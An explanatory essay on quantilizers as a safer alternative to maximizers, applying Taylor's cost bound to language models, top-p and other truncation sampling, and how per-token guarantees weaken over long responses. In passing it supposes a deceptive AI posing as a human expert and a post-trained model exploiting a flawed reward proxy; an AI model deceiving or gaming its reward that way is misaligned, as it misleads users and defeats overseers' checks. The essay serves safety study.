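# Quantilization of language models and the limits set by the size of the action space

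## What a quantilizer is and what a language model outputs

A quantilizer is a design for an AI agent that chooses at random among good options instead of taking the best one. It starts from a base distribution, which lists possible actions and the probability that a trusted source, such as a careful person, would take each one. It ranks the actions by a score, keeps the best-scoring fraction q of the probability, and draws its action from that part. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the design in 2015 in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a paper at AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop. The design responds to the worry that a score rarely captures everything people care about. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), reprints Taylor's example of a stock-trading agent that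 maximizes its winnings without regard to whether it causes a market crash.

Language models seem to supply the base distribution that a quantilizer needs. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned from an enormous body of human writing, and at every step it outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. Can an engineer get the quantilizer's safety guarantee by cutting GPT-3's output to its top q? One answer is that this works only when the action space, the set of things the agent can choose between, is small. To test that answer, it helps to know exactly what the guarantee is and what a language model assigns probabilities to.

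### The definition and the cost bound

P(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer. To build Q, we sort the actions from highest score to lowest, keep actions from the top until their base probabilities total q, and drop the rest. If the last action kept would push the total past q, we keep only enough of its probability to bring the total to exactly q. We then divide the kept probabilities by q so that they sum to 1.

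At q = 1 the agent discards no actions, so it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0 the agent becomes a maximizer, but it still never takes an action that has zero probability under the base distribution.

The safety property comes from that division by q. An action wholly above the cut ends up with P(a)/q, an action on the cut with something less, and an action below it with zero. So for every action:

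Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q

The ratio Q(a)/P(a) is the likelihood ratio, and under a quantilizer it never exceeds 1/q. Now suppose that each action also carries a hidden cost c(a), zero or greater, which the score leaves out and which nobody knows how to write down. The quantilizer's expected cost is the sum of Q(a)·c(a) over all actions. Put P(a)/q in place of Q(a) in every term. Since no cost is negative, no term can get smaller, and therefore:

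Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ P(a)·c(a)

The sum on the right is the expected cost of following the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer, which draws from the top 10% of actions, can do at most 10 times as much hidden damage on average as its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. The argument assumes nothing about c except its sign. The bound also doesn't depend on the number of actions, so the claim about small action spaces looks odd if it is about this theorem.

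### A worked example

Take four actions with the base probabilities and scores below, and set q = 0.2.

| Action | Base probability | Score | Quantilizer's probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 3 | 0.25 | 1 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | 0.50 | 5 |
| D | 0.05 | 10 | 0.25 | 5 |

Starting from the highest score, the quantilizer takes all of D's probability (0.05), all of C's (0.10), and 0.05 of B's 0.25, for a total of 0.2. Dividing each of these amounts by 0.2 gives the fourth column. The mean score is 2.35 under the base distribution and 5.75 under the quantilizer, and no likelihood ratio exceeds 5.

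Suppose D, the action with the best score, does 60 units of hidden harm and the other actions do none. The base distribution gives D a probability of 1 in 20, so its expected harm is 3. The quantilizer chooses D one time in four, so its expected harm is 15, five times as much and the most the bound allows. A maximizer chooses D every time, so its expected harm is 60.

### Why an unknown cost calls for randomizing

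Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected score possible for a strategy that keeps expected cost within 1/q times the base cost for every non-negative cost function.

Any strategy with that guarantee must respect the cap on likelihood ratios. If it gave some action more than 1/q times its base probability, a cost function that put all the cost on that action would break the bound. Under this cap, the strategy with the highest expected score is the quantilizer, which raises the probability of the best-scoring action to its cap, then that of the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

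This is also why the agent has to choose at random. An agent that always takes the same action a has a likelihood ratio of 1/P(a) there, and if the unknown cost falls on a, the agent incurs all of it. In the example, always taking D gives a ratio of 20, and always taking C gives a ratio of 10. Only A and B can be taken every time without exceeding the limit of 5, and the better of them scores 3. By randomizing, the quantilizer reaches an expected score of 5.75 under the same limit.

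The gap between fixed and random choice widens when the base distribution gives every action a low probability. If no action has a base probability above one in a million, every fixed choice has a ratio of at least a million, while a quantilizer at q = 0.2 still has a ratio of 5. In that respect, a large action space makes the quantilizer's cap more valuable.

MIRI describes quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough. An old objection to satisficing is that building a maximizer to do the work is an acceptable way to reach the threshold. A quantilizer avoids this problem if handing its decisions to a maximizer is very unlikely under its base distribution. The argument therefore depends on the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, treats the base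 distribution as defining the domain in which the score is well-behaved, and assumes that the unknown cost has a bounded average there. If the trusted source itself occasionally does terrible things, even a small multiple of its average cost may be very large.

The sign of the hidden term matters just as much. If D still has a hidden cost of 60 but A, the most common action, has a hidden benefit of 5, the two cancel under the base distribution. It picks D one time in twenty, for an average cost of 3, and A six times in ten, for an average benefit of 3. The net hidden cost is zero, so the cap of five times that cost is also zero. But the quantilizer never takes A, so it loses the benefit, and its net hidden cost is 15. Taylor's paper acknowledges a weakness of this kind in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. It also acknowledges a weakness with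 repeated choice, where the caps on successive steps can multiply.

### Measuring the departure from the base distribution

Two standard quantities put a number on how far Q has moved from P. Max-divergence is the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio:

max-divergence = log max Q(a)/P(a)

For a quantilizer it is at most log(1/q), so a limit on max-divergence is Taylor's cost guarantee in another notation. KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) averages the logarithm of the ratio over the actions that the new policy takes:

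KL divergence = Σ Q(a) · log(Q(a)/P(a))

KL divergence is the quantilizer's average log ratio and max-divergence is the maximum, so KL divergence never exceeds max-divergence. In the four-action example, max-divergence is log 5, or about 1.61 using natural logarithms. The quantilizer chooses actions with a ratio of 5 three quarters of the time and otherwise chooses B, which has a ratio of 1 and so a log ratio of zero. KL divergence is therefore 0.75 × 1.61, or about 1.21.

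A policy can have a small KL divergence from the base distribution and still make some actions far more likely. Suppose an action has a base probability of one in a hundred million, and a new policy takes it one time in a hundred, scaling everything else down slightly. The likelihood ratio for that action is a million. Yet the KL divergence is only about 0.13, roughly a tenth of the quantilizer's, because 99% of the weight in the average falls on actions whose probabilities have barely changed. If the rare action is the catastrophic one, its expected cost has gone up a millionfold. A small KL divergence does limit how often the new policy can take actions that are very rare under the base distribution, but it gives no fixed multiplier like the one Taylor proved.

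### Top by score and top by probability

If we rank the four actions by base probability instead of score, the top 0.2 lies entirely within A, which has a probability of 0.6. The agent then takes A every time, and its mean score falls from 2.35 to 1. The same thing happens whenever the most probable action has a probability of at least q, because the top q then contains only that action.

The phrase "the top q of the distribution" can describe ranking actions by score or by probability, and much of the confusion about language models and quantilizers begins with this ambiguity. Taylor's definition ranks actions by score and uses the base distribution only to determine how much probability each action contributes. A language model outputs probabilities without a separate score, so a proposal to keep the top q of GPT-3's output, with nothing else added, can only mean ranking by probability.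 Top-p sampling, a common way of generating text, makes this kind of cut.

The cost bound still holds when actions are ranked by probability instead of by task score. Its proof used only the fact that the agent keeps a fraction q of the base probability and rescales it, which is true for any ranking. Always taking A gives a likelihood ratio of 1/0.6, about 1.67, well below the limit of 5. However, a quantilizer accepts more risk than imitation in order to score better on a task, and a cut by probability loses that reason for the risk because it only makes behavior more typical. Formally, the cut is a quantilizer whose score is typicality, but it would not help with a task such as trading stocks.

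### How a language model builds text

GPT-3 writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and the vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens a model can produce. Developers usually build that list by byte-pair encoding, which *Large Language Models* (2026) explains with toy strings. The procedure finds the most frequent pair of neighboring symbols, say a followed by b, and adds a new symbol that stands for the pair. It then repeats these steps, treating the new symbol like any other. After enough rounds, most common words have their own token, while rare words remain in pieces.

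OpenAI built the vocabulary of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, from the 256 possible values of a byte. Radford, Wu and colleagues explain in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that starting from Unicode characters would have required a base vocabulary of over 130,000 symbols before the first merge, whereas bytes can still represent any string. Adding 50,000 merged tokens and one token that marks the end of a text to the 256 bytes gives a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, according to *Småprat* (2021), a paper on adapting a dialogue model to Swedish. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters but uses the same tokenization as GPT-2, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it.

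Given the text so far, the model outputs 50,257 probabilities that sum to 1. A sampling program draws one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. This is what "autoregressive" means, and it defines a probability for any longer text through the chain rule of probability, which *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on the model Gopher, writes in this form:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

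If the model gives "the" a probability of 0.1, "cat" a probability of 0.02 after "the", and "sat" a probability of 0.3 after "the cat", then the probability of "the cat sat" is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.0006. The same model therefore supplies base distributions over both next tokens and whole responses, and the action space is far larger for whole responses.

If each action is a single token, there are 50,257 actions. A program can list them all, score each one if a score is available, and find the exact cutoff. If each action is a whole response, there are far more. A string of only 20 tokens can take 50,257²⁰ forms, or about 10⁹⁴, and a string that fills GPT-3's context window, the 2,048 tokens it can handle at once, can take about 10⁹⁶²⁸. There are even more possible policies, meaning rules that fix a response to every possible prompt.

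The number of possible strings depends much more on their length than on the vocabulary, since each additional token multiplies the number by the size of the vocabulary. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 200,019 tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss and 32,768 for Mistral Large 2. These vocabularies allow about 10¹⁰⁶ and 10⁹⁰ different 20-token strings, respectively.

Most of those strings are gibberish to which the model gives almost no probability, so the raw count overstates the number of plausible responses. Perplexity, which expresses a model's average uncertainty as a number of equally likely choices, gives a rough correction. Radford and colleagues measured a perplexity of about 17.5 per word for the largest GPT-2 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At that perplexity, a 20-word passage has something like 10²⁵ plausible versions. That is too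 many to rank exactly, but sampling from the model is easy, and samples are enough to estimate where the top q begins. This is the idea behind best-of-n, the practice of drawing n responses and returning the highest-scoring one. The number of samples needed depends mostly on q, not on the size of the response space. For example, it takes about a thousand draws, on average, to find one response from the top thousandth.

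Tokens have a different drawback. In the middle of a sentence the next token is often nearly certain, and a quantilizer can then change the distribution only a little. If one token has a probability of 0.99, all the others together have 0.01, and at q = 0.2 the quantilizer can raise that to 0.05 at most. The near-certain token keeps at least 95% of the probability even if it has the worst score in the vocabulary.

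### GPT-3 as the trusted source

The cost bound compares the quantilizer with the base distribution, so it guarantees little if the base distribution is unsafe. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post that applies the proposal to GPT-style models, asks for a distribution that one could sample many times without getting a bad output. Since nobody knows how to write down such a distribution, the post suggests training a model on human text and prompting it with the words of a good person who is about to describe how they would carry out the task. It points out that people who merely believe they are good also write like that. Lowering q adds a second problem, because the rare, high-scoring outputs may come from stranger authors than the ordinary ones do, including a deceptive AI that poses as a brilliant human biologist.

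The post concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model. Whatever makes a quantilizer more powerful also makes it more dangerous, and the many samples it needs take a lot of compute. One commenter replied that the statistical trade-off was probably a smaller problem than the training distribution, which was never safe to begin with. That seems right for GPT-3. Its probabilities approximate how people write on the internet, which is far from how a careful person would act. Models that developers have since trained further by reinforcement learning still output a probability for every token, but those probabilities no longer estimate how often people would write that token.

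Ryan Carey (2021) claims in *RyanCarey's Shortform* that GPT-3 is already a quantilizer, though a very weak one, even without a cut. This makes sense if the base distribution is human text in general, the action is a whole document, and a document scores 1 if it begins with the user's prompt and 0 if it does not. Sampling a continuation of the prompt is then the same as sampling from the top-scoring fraction q of all documents, where q is the probability that a person would have written that prompt. For a prompt of 20 tokens with a typical probability of one in ten each, q is 10⁻²⁰, so the guarantee allows hidden harm up to 10²⁰ times that of average human writing, which is too weak a limit to be useful in practice.

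The huge factor depends on the choice of base distribution, though. If the base distribution is what people write after that particular prompt, an accurate model that samples without any cut has q = 1 and a factor of 1. Both calculations are correct, and they describe the same model producing the same text. In the second, all the risk comes from the base distribution, and the theorem doesn't limit that risk. For example, if the prompt is the opening of a manual for writing computer viruses, the model accurately imitates people who write computer viruses.

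## Restricting GPT-3 to the most probable next tokens

The most literal way to quantilize GPT-3 is to restrict it to the most probable next tokens at every step. Engineers routinely do this to improve the prose, not for safety. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method as nucleus sampling, and most people now call it top-p.

### A quantilizer that ranks tokens by their probability

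At each step, a top-p program does four things:

1. It sorts the vocabulary from the most probable token to the least.
2. It adds up probabilities from the top and stops as soon as the total reaches p.
3. It drops every other token and divides each kept probability by the total it reached, p′.
4. It draws the next token from what remains.

Since p′ is at least p, every kept token satisfies:

Q(x)/P(x) = 1/p′ ≤ 1/p

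Top-p sampling is a quantilizer with q = p, in which the action is a single token and the score is the model's own probability. It differs only at the boundary, where Taylor's quantilizer keeps just enough of the last token's probability to reach exactly q, while top-p keeps all of it. Top-p therefore removes slightly less, and the cost bound still holds.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker et al., 2024) lists a model's probabilities for the next token after a fantasy passage ending "The battle that ensued": "was" 70.3%, "lasted" 9.5%, "between" 6.2%, "left" 4.5% and "would" 3.2%. The first three total 86.0%, so top-p sampling with p = 0.9 also keeps "left", which brings the total to 90.5%. It then multiplies each kept token's probability by about 1.105, which raises "was" to 77.7%. A strict 0.9-quantilizer would keep only 4.0 of the 4.5 percentage points for "left" and multiply the probabilities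 of the other three by about 1.111.

The boundary token, which takes the total probability past p, makes more difference when p is low. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that, averaged over five open models, p = 0.6 keeps about 7 tokens with 72% of the probability, while p = 0.9 keeps about 86 tokens with 92%.

All the kept tokens have the same likelihood ratio, so KL divergence and max-divergence are equal, and at p = 0.95 neither exceeds 0.051. Expected hidden cost at that step can rise by at most 5.3%. This guarantee is strong because the policy has barely changed. The usual values of p, which *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) puts between 0.9 and 0.95, are close to pure imitation in Taylor's terms. They give the user fewer implausible tokens but no progress toward any goal.

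The guarantee also depends on a second setting, temperature. A sampling program with temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so values above 1 flatten the distribution. Nguyen and colleagues' other example is a sentence defining a rainbow, where the model gives "light" 98.3% and "moisture" 0.05%. At a temperature of 3, "moisture" rises to 2.7%, and top-p then keeps it and raises it to 3.0%, about sixty times its original probability. The 1/p cap still holds relative to the distribution after temperature is applied, which is the model's own distribution when T = 1. La Rosa (2026) reports in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* that 1.0 was the default in OpenAI's and Anthropic's interface documentation in July 2026, while other common defaults were 0.6 and 0.8.

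### The unreliable tail

Holtzman and colleagues wanted to explain why text sampled from GPT-2's full distribution drifts into nonsense. One of their samples, about stranded whales, contains the invented word "umidauda", apparently a species of bird. They blamed the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but that the model gives too much probability in total. The nucleus, the part of the distribution worth keeping, usually contains between one and a thousand tokens.

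Even a small tail of implausible tokens degrades a long text. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that draws an implausible token 3% of the time. The chance that it generates 500 tokens without drawing one is about one in four million, and each implausible token becomes part of the text the model has to continue.

To compare methods, Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of web pages that OpenAI had held out of its training data. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens and measured how predictable the text was to the model (its perplexity) and how often the passages ended up repeating themselves in a loop. They also computed HUSE, which measures how hard it is for a classifier to tell machine text from human text, given the model's probability for each passage and people's ratings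 of how typical it is. Twenty people rated each of 200 passages per method. Two of the alternatives were top-k, which keeps a fixed number k of tokens, and beam search, which extends several partial texts at once to find a whole text with high probability.

| Method | Perplexity | Repetition (%) | HUSE (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28 | – |
| Most probable token every time | 1.50 | 73.66 | – |
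| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94 | – |
| Sampling without a cut | 22.73 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36 | 0.97 |

Samples from the full distribution are much less predictable than human writing, and dropping the least likely tokens, which hold about 5% of the probability at each step, removes most of the gap. Truncation also gives zero probability to some words that people use, which would have pushed the truncated methods' HUSE scores close to zero. The team therefore mixed 10% of the full distribution back in before scoring these methods, so the score of 0.97 is for top-p with this mixture.

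As p approaches 0, top-p becomes a maximizer of typicality, as the second row of the table shows. The proxy score, which is the model's own probability, goes up, but the text gets worse, with nearly three quarters of it caught in loops. Quantilizers were designed to avoid this failure. Human text has a much lower probability per token than text from beam search. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this difference is intrinsic to language, because people avoid stating the obvious, and that larger models trained in the same way are unlikely to fix it.

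### What a probability threshold can guarantee

The cost bound compares the truncated model with the untruncated model. A comparison with human writing would be more useful, but the likelihood ratio relative to people is infinite if the untruncated model gives any probability to a token that no person would write in that context. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under one assumption, a threshold can remove all such tokens.

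Let P*(x) be the true probability of token x, which in practice means its probability in the process that produces internet text. The assumption is that the model never underestimates a token too badly:

P(x) ≥ e^(−δ) · P*(x) for every token x

Because probabilities sum to 1, a limit on underestimates is also a limit on overestimates. The tokens other than x have a total true probability of 1 − P*(x), so the model gives them at least e^(−δ) times that amount. What remains for x is at most:

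P(x) ≤ 1 − e^(−δ) · (1 − P*(x))

If P*(x) is zero, the right-hand side is 1 − e^(−δ). Any token to which the model assigns a probability above that threshold must therefore have a nonzero true probability, so a program that keeps only such tokens never writes an impossible one.

The program also discards many good tokens. If the model may underestimate a token's probability by as much as 10%, the threshold is 0.1, and only "was" remains in the battle sentence. If it may underestimate by half, the threshold is 0.5. Thresholds used in practice are far lower. Garcés Arias and colleagues tested fixed floors such as 0.0003 and 0.0009, and the theorem would cover the first of these only for a model that never underestimates any token's probability by more than 0.03%. Probably no language model is that accurate. The theorem explains why cutting low-probability tokens helps, but its guarantee doesn't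 cover the settings that people use. Finlayson and colleagues point out that it also applies less well to top-p than to a fixed floor. Top-p fixes the total probability kept, so it includes tokens with very small probabilities where the distribution is flat.

By the same inequality, a token just above the threshold may have a true probability arbitrarily close to zero, so the likelihood ratio relative to human writing is still unbounded. Doubling the threshold would bound it, since every remaining token would have a true probability of at least half what the model assigns. But that would exclude even more good words, and it wouldn't necessarily exclude harmful ones, since people write those too.

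Part of the error comes from the model's design. GPT-2 computes some 50,000 token probabilities from only about a thousand numbers, so it can't represent every possible distribution. Finlayson and colleagues used this restriction to build a sampler that can reject a probable but bad token while keeping a less probable good one, which no threshold can do. Human judges only narrowly preferred it to a threshold rule (43% to 38%, with the rest ties), and it has to solve an optimization problem every few tokens.

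To measure how many good words truncation loses, Garcés Arias and colleagues ran human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles through five open models and counted how often the writer's next token fell outside the cut. This happened about 8% of the time with top-p at 0.9 and 4% at 0.95, and the lost tokens were disproportionately content words. The writer's token was typically one of the model's two most probable, but its average rank was between 50 and 155. A fixed probability floor of 0.0003 lost 4.2% of human tokens while keeping about 91 candidates per step. In the same analysis, top-p at 0.9 lost 8.8% while keeping about 86.

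Those figures only partly fit the claim that the tail is unreliable. The tokens that top-p removed at 0.9 had a total model probability of about 8%, and people chose them 8.8% of the time, so the tail's total probability is about right on average over these models. The model could still be giving that probability to the wrong tokens, and Garcés Arias and colleagues warn against treating the match as proof that the probabilities are accurate. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* accounts for both the unreliable tail and its roughly correct total by treating a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and a smoothing distribution that keeps every token's probability above zero. Good truncation removes the smoothing without removing tokens that the true distribution supports. Top-p often removes those tokens too. For example, in a document that starts with "Donald",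 it removes every next word except "Trump".

### Newer rules, and steps with nothing to cut

Nguyen and colleagues proposed min-p as an improvement on top-p. It keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1 and a temperature of 1, the threshold after "The battle that ensued" is 7.03%, so min-p keeps "was" and "lasted". In the rainbow sentence, it keeps only "light". Min-p has no fixed q. Its likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the total probability of the tokens it keeps, so the cap changes from step to step.

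The claimed benefit of min-p appears at high temperatures. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Mistral 7B scored 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with top-p at a temperature of 1.5. At a temperature of 0.7, top-p scored slightly higher, 36.1% to 35.2%.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence for min-p and disputed nearly all of it. The original human study had left out the scores for plain sampling, which made up a third of its data. Schaeffer and colleagues ran twelve separate comparisons on the full data, and min-p was significantly better in one after correction for multiple tests. They also ran a large sweep on GSM8K with the same number of settings for each sampler, and min-p did about as well as the others.

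La Rosa's test of thirteen open-weight models explains much of the disagreement. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of the models lost 17 to 38 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, mostly because their text degenerated and never reached an answer. In the fragile models that La Rosa tested with truncation, every rule recovered accuracy at 1.3. Where accuracy held up, no rule beat plain sampling by more than 3.3 points at 0.7 or 1.0, though with only 50 questions per test the true gain could be as large as 9. So min-p's gains at high temperature look real, but they come from restoring accuracy in models run beyond the usual settings, and other rules can do the same. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed a rule whose choice of tokens doesn't depend on temperature. La Rosa reports that on GSM8K it clearly outperforms the older rules only above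 a temperature of 2.

Truncation changes so little at normal temperatures partly because many steps have almost nothing to cut. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy, or average surprise of the next token, for over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B produced while solving competition math problems. The exponential of entropy gives an effective number of equally likely options. At 50.64% of positions the entropy was below 0.01, which means the top token had a probability of at least 99%, so top-p at any setting up to 0.99 keeps only that token. Only 20% of positions had an entropy above 0.672, or about two effective options. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) likewise reports that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total entropy.

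*OLLM* (Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri, 2026) reports a sharply different result. In a small distilled model working on math problems, only about 15% of positions had an entropy below 1, while 58% had an entropy above 3, which corresponds to about twenty options. The model's size may explain part of the difference. But the fine-tuned baseline in the same paper predicts the next token correctly about 74% of the time, which would be surprising if most positions had that many plausible options. Wang and colleagues' picture seems more likely to be right for capable models writing out their reasoning, though fiction or news would leave more room for choice.

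If so, only a small fraction of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary are plausible at a typical step. Restricting the model to the most probable tokens then matters mainly at the minority of positions where several tokens are plausible, and where a word such as "however", "suppose" or "since" sets the direction of the reasoning. Wang and colleagues changed the temperature at those positions alone. Lowering it, which favors the most probable words, hurt the model's math scores much more than lowering it at all the other positions did.

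### Probable strings and typical strings

One could treat whole strings as the actions and keep the most probable ones, instead of truncating the distribution over next tokens at each step. The result is very different, because the most probable string is usually nothing like the strings a model tends to produce.

If a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about ten million times less probable, but there are more than 10²⁸ such sequences, so in practice people see results close to 60 heads and never see 100. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) relies on a similar theorem about language models. As a sampled text gets longer, its average surprise per token converges to the average entropy of the model's predictions at each step. Nearly all long samples therefore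 have an average surprise close to that entropy, while a string chosen for maximum probability is far less surprising.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ to each of 10,000 odd strings, such as one word repeated over and over, and a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ to each of about 10¹⁶ ordinary strings. Each odd string is a million times more probable than any ordinary one. But the odd strings have a total probability of only 10⁻⁶, so random sampling produces one about once in a million tries.

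A program that keeps the 10,000 most probable strings will therefore keep only junk. A quantilizer instead keeps a fraction q of the total probability. At q = 0.95 it keeps all the odd strings, but their share rises only from 1 in a million to about 1.05 in a million. Their share is 1% at q = 0.0001 and 100% at q = 0.000001. In each case it grows by a factor of no more than 1/q, as the theorem requires. Ranking whole strings by probability is thus nearly harmless when q is close to 1, but useless when q is very small.

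Real models behave much like this. Holtzman and colleagues found that when beam search tracked 64 or more partial texts, GPT-2 tended to stop immediately after the prompt, because an empty continuation was more probable than any other text the search could find. They also found that a repeated phrase becomes more probable with each repetition, which keeps loops going.

Top-p sampling filters each token rather than whole strings, so it removes a string if even one token falls outside the nucleus, however ordinary the rest may be. If 8% of human tokens fell outside the nucleus at p = 0.9, independently of each other, fewer than one in five human passages of 20 tokens would pass. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that the exclusions may cluster, in which case more would pass. Text stuck in a loop passes easily, because each repeated word is highly probable by the time it comes up. The resulting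 bias is easy to detect. Simple classifiers that used only the predictability and variety of the wording separated machine text from human text with an average AUC of about 0.97 across many sampling methods, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Small changes at each token add up over a passage, and the per-token caps on the likelihood ratio multiply.

### Whether the model is a base distribution to trust

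Top-p stays so close to the untruncated model that each token it produces is about as safe as one from that model. The prompt matters far more than the value of p to the safety of GPT-3's text. On Carey's reading, in which the prompt sets q, a 20-token prompt can allow a factor of 10²⁰, while top-p at 0.95 adds only about 5% per token.

Carey's reading assumes that the model imitates human writing, which was roughly true of GPT-3 on its release. Developers now post-train their models on example conversations, human ratings and automatically checked tasks to shape their answers. Yang and colleagues compared Llama 2 and Llama 3 models before and after post-training and found that it reduced the effective number of next-token options by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of a response, the number sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2, so restricting the model to its most probable tokens would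 remove almost nothing.

Yang and colleagues also gave base models a short opening in the style of a chat assistant, such as "Sure", and the number of options fell for them too. They suggest that post-training mostly steers a model into a narrow style it had already learned. If that is right, post-training works somewhat like a prompt the developer wrote in advance, and in Carey's terms it has its own low q, which nobody has measured.

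Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also changes a model's next-token probabilities. Wang and colleagues followed a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model through such training and found that about 87% of the positions where the next token was most uncertain were the same at the end as at the beginning. The training mainly altered the probabilities at those positions, which now partly reflect what earned a reward.

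The cost bound works for any base distribution with a low expected hidden cost, even one that isn't human-like. A model that developers have trained to refuse dangerous requests may well have a lower expected hidden cost than GPT-3. With an accurate imitation of careful people, we could argue that disasters are rare because careful people rarely cause them, but for a post-trained model the evidence has to come from testing, which is weakest for rare events. And if the reward in training was a flawed proxy score, the model may already have learned to exploit its flaws. A quantilizer that used this model as its base distribution would then reproduce the behavior it is supposed to prevent, even at q = 1.

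People outside the developer may also be unable to see the token probabilities. A company can offer top-p as a setting without revealing them, but a quantilizer that ranks tokens by some other score needs the probability of every candidate. A list of the twenty most probable tokens would be enough after a sentence about rainbows. It would often be too short where many continuations are plausible, since top-p at 0.9 keeps 86 tokens on average in the open models that Garcés Arias and colleagues tested. Users can still sample from an interface that returns only text, but the samples come from the distribution left after the company applies its own temperature and cutoffs. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the full distribution at every step.

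## What happens to the guarantee over many steps

With top-p sampling at 0.95, each token can raise the expected hidden cost by about 5%. A response is often hundreds of tokens long, and the bound on the whole response gets weaker with every token. This bound is the one that matters for safety, because whether a response does harm usually depends on the whole text. In a prescription, for example, "fifty" may be the right number or a fatal one, depending on the rest of the text.

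### How the limits combine

Write x₁, …, x_T for the T tokens of a response. By the chain rule, the probability of the response is a product over steps, both for the base distribution P and for the quantilized version Q. The likelihood ratio of the whole response is therefore also a product, with one factor per token. If no factor exceeds 1/q, then:

Q(x₁, …, x_T) / P(x₁, …, x_T) ≤ (1/q)^T

The argument for a single action then applies unchanged, with the response as the action, so the expected hidden cost is at most (1/q)^T times the base cost. In logarithms, the per-step limits on max-divergence add up to T · log(1/q).

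| q at each token | Limit over 20 tokens | Over 100 tokens | Over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9977 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 10 |
| 0.9772 | 1.6 | 10 | 10¹⁰ |
| 0.95 | 2.8 | 169 | 1.9 × 10²² |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 37,600 | 5.7 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 0.1 | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |

Setting p = 0.9, which is ordinary for writing prose, allows the hidden cost to grow by a factor of about 37,600 over 100 tokens. Holding the factor at 10 requires a q of about 0.977 per token for a 100-token response and about 0.998 for a 1,000-token one, but cuts that mild barely change the model.

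A response can reach the limit exactly. Suppose a model has memorized a private letter of 100 tokens and, given the text before it, assigns each next token of the letter a probability of 0.9. Under ordinary sampling, it reproduces the whole letter about once in 37,600 tries. With top-p at 0.9, the nucleus contains only the letter's next token at every step, so the model reproduces the letter every time. If the hidden cost is the leak, its expected value grows by the full factor of about 37,600.

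The probability of harm should grow far less when the harm can be worded in many ways. Top-p removes most of the ways to phrase dangerous advice, but also most of the ways to phrase harmless advice, so the relative probability of the two may hardly change. Many steps also remove less probability than the setting allows. The open models that Garcés Arias and colleagues tested kept 92% of the probability on average at p = 0.9. If every step kept that much, the probability of a harmful output could still grow by a factor of about 4,200 over 100 tokens, which is far too large for a safety guarantee.

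### A two-step example

Suppose a model writes two tokens, each independently a with probability 0.9 or b with probability 0.1. The score is the number of b's. Only the response "bb" has a cost, of 100, that the score doesn't include, as when one dose of a drug is safe but two are dangerous. The table compares the base distribution with a quantilizer that ranks whole responses and two that rank single tokens.

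| Response | Base probability | Whole response, q = 0.1 | Each token, q = 0.1 | Each token, q = 0.316 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| ab | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.22 |
| ba | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.22 |
| bb | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| **Expected score** | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2 | 0.63 |
| **Expected hidden cost** | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10 |

The whole-response quantilizer takes all of the probability of "bb" (0.01) and half of the probability of "ab" and "ba" (0.09 out of 0.18), then divides by 0.1. Its expected cost is 10 times the base cost, which is within the theorem's bound. For the per-token quantilizer, b fills the top 0.1 at each step, so it writes "bb" every time, and its expected cost is 100 times the base cost.

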